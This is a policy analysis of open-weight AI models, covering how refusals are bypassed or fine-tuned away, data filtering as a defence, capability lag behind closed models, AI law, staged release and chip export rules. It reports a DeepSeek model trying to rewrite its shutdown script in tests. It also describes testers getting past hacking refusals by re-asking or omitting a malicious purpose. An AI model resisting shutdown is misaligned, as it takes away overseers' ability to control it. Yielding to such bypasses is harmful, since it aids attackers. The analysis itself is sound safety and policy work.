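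Users have already made thousands of altered text models without the original refusals, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sometimes a malicious user doesn't need to alter the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US testing centre then called CAISI, found that the Chinese company's model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without giving a reason.

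### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training is easy to undo because it mostly hides the model's capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it. A developer that plans to release the weights therefore has a strong reason to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data.

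The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. A keyword filter cleared about 92% of the documents. The strictest version removed all the others, while a milder version, used late in training, kept those that a classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

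They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly. Attackers could usually undo earlier defences within several hundred steps.

These results have important limits. The models were small, and the tests used biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they did not measure whether anyone could make a weapon. A filtered model could also make good use of a passage containing the answer when given one. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find such a passage could read it without the model, which is some comfort, though a novice may still need the model to explain it. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics reduced this weakness, but no defence the researchers tested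 withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and report that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. Defences that developers add after the main training look weaker still. In *TamperBench*, Hossain (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that these defences largely failed.

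Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a standard should not require open-weight models to be tamper-proof. It could instead require developers to filter the most dangerous biology out of the training data, and to report how much data and computation their own testers needed to restore that knowledge.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate of the lag is for hacking. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the strongest closed models.

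| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two groups used different tests, so the rise between July and October does not mean that open models have fallen further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because some developers train their models on the public questions. Nobody has a comparable estimate for biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

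An average lag can also understate what a patient attacker could do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a simulated attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet in one of its ten runs, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. If its true success rate is about 10%, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders, though. In a real attack, they could notice the failed attempts, which would make repetition riskier.

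Repeated attempts are also cheap. UK AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. It paid $12.50 per task for Claude and estimated that DeepSeek would cost $0.28.

### What defenders can do with the time

If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability about six months after closed ones, safeguards on closed models keep that ability from most criminals during that time. How much harm this prevents depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

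Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw in software that many hospitals use. The hospitals start repairing their systems at once, and each month they repair a fixed share, *r*, of those still vulnerable. When an open-weight model with the same ability arrives after *m* months, the share still vulnerable is

(1 − *r*)^*m*

| Share repaired each month | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
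|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 28% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

In this invented example, hospitals that work quickly are better off with four months than slow hospitals are with seven. Funding security staff at small hospitals may therefore protect patients more than extending the lag by a few months.

Security fixes can also help attackers if software makers publish them before sending them to users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers of widely used software should shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users, because a criminal no longer needs much skill to attack users during that delay.

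Six months is very little time to put safeguards in place for biology. The EU's draft law on screening DNA orders appeared in December 2025 and still needs approval, so it has already taken longer than the lag for hacking.

In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tests, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the English-speaking countries' cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can restrict powerful hacking tools to responsible users any longer. This may be right in the long run, but it is too gloomy about the next few months.

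### The law on open-weight and foreign models

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from writing some of the technical documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU. If the model has systemic risk, they lose these exemptions and must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, as they would for a closed model.

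The Code of Practice also covers open-weight models. Its signatories commit to using safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and to considering how they will release the model. The commitment to protect weights from theft ends once the weights are public. The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights either, since it counts letting others modify or copy a model as deployment. But many open models fall below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations and California's of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The stronger models of mid-2026 may have crossed the EU threshold, and the Commission can still designate any that have not.

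Under the American revenue test, the heaviest state duties might not apply to Z.ai before 2029, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. Those duties apply only to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and that its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, its revenue would first exceed $500 million in 2028.

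Even when a law covers a foreign developer, authorities may be unable to enforce it. The European Commission could fine a Chinese company with no office, staff or bank account in Europe, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the fine. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order could restrict the company's app but had no effect on weights that Italians had already downloaded.

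Authorities have more power over local companies that distribute or use the model. The Commission could ask a website to stop hosting the weights, which would make new copies harder to find. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there can become responsible as the model's provider. Neither measure stops people who have already downloaded the weights from using them for fraud.

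The United States has relied on similar indirect measures. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October 2026 the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models. It was using procurement bans instead, while American companies made their models harder to distil. The federal testing framework under Executive Order 14409 so far does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

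### The case for and against open release

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an AI company. The developer cannot withdraw the model or raise its price, and rival firms can adapt it to new tasks. Researchers can also study its internal workings, which they can rarely do with a closed model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

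The argument from defence became more persuasive in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* adds that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict whom attackers will choose next. A small company outside the United States may have to use an open-weight model or defend itself without AI.

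Restricting open models would also leave a lot of misuse unaffected. Scams that use fake bank messages don't require a frontier model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that criminals may already have tools that serve them better than a general-purpose model would.

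A developer cannot correct a mistake in a model after releasing its weights. If a closed model gives novices real help with a virus, its developer can quickly block the requests, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep getting that help. Defenders may also gain less than attackers from open weights. The critic Papadatos told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

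The balance between the benefits and risks of an open release depends on what the model can do. Thousands of honest security teams can use a model that finds software flaws, and once they repair a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it. Far fewer people need private, unmonitored help with dangerous viruses, and vetted access could serve most of them. A standard should therefore be much quicker to block an open release because of biological abilities than because of hacking abilities, and it should not restrict models that are merely good at writing messages.

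### Staged release and tests of altered versions

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only through its own service and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their first results on 23 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, but they had no power to delay the release of the weights.

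Eleven days is too short for a thorough test. A standard could require two months between the stages for the most capable models, with access for public testers throughout. Even then, developers would see only some of the likely misuse, because a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring will wait until the weights can be downloaded.

Tests of altered versions can fill part of that gap. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for its hosted service and for releasing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers that DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

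| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis of critical "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

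DeepSeek will test every model without the filters of its hosted service before releasing the weights. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them. This behaviour is a failure of control rather than misuse, but a criminal who downloads a model also gets it without the filters.

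The policy is an improvement on deciding case by case, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, the tiers depend on what other companies have released, so one careless release can move every similar model into L1 without making any of them safer. Second, removing the outer filters is only part of what a malicious user would do, so DeepSeek should also fine-tune a copy on dangerous material and test the result. This would take little computation. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, and fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the same amount of text would take about 1/50,000 of the computation used for its original training.

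Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee that approves DeepSeek's releases has at least seven members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. A government could make the promises more credible by requiring outside testing of L2 and L3 models.

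### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

The United States can also try to slow the training of foreign models. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them train models without importing the chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an American licence for advanced AI chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

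The rule could lengthen the lag. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. In the hospital example, a longer lag would most help the defenders who are slow to act.

However, the rule does nothing about models already public, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. It also depends on who rents the computers, not on what the model can do, so it may slow a harmless translation model as much as a dangerous one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power for training is one of the few chokepoints left, so the rule is defensible as a way to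 gain time. But it gives Chinese developers no reason to make their models safer, whereas a licence that depended on tests before release might give them one.

### Uneven national rules

If one country requires strong safeguards and another does not, a malicious user can download a model from the second. Honest customers may move too, if strict rules make domestic models more expensive or more likely to refuse. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers that release weights. Good American models could win customers from less careful developers, but criminals will still choose whichever model helps them most.

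Strict rules in one country are still worth having while its companies lead, because the rules delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities. This delay ends if a less regulated country catches up, so the leading countries have a reason to agree on common rules.

An agreement with China looks difficult but possible. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source AI, but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. China's standards committee already warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Neither government would gain from a model that helped terrorists make a virus.

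The two governments could require the same test for biological weapons, including on fine-tuned copies, before any developer releases weights. They would not need to agree on political speech, copyright or ordinary fraud. Each side could check the other's compliance more easily than in most arms-control agreements, because it could download the finished model and run the test itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But they would find violations only after a model was public, so the agreement would also need to give foreign testers access before release. Both governments may resist this because it could reveal how far ahead their best developers are.
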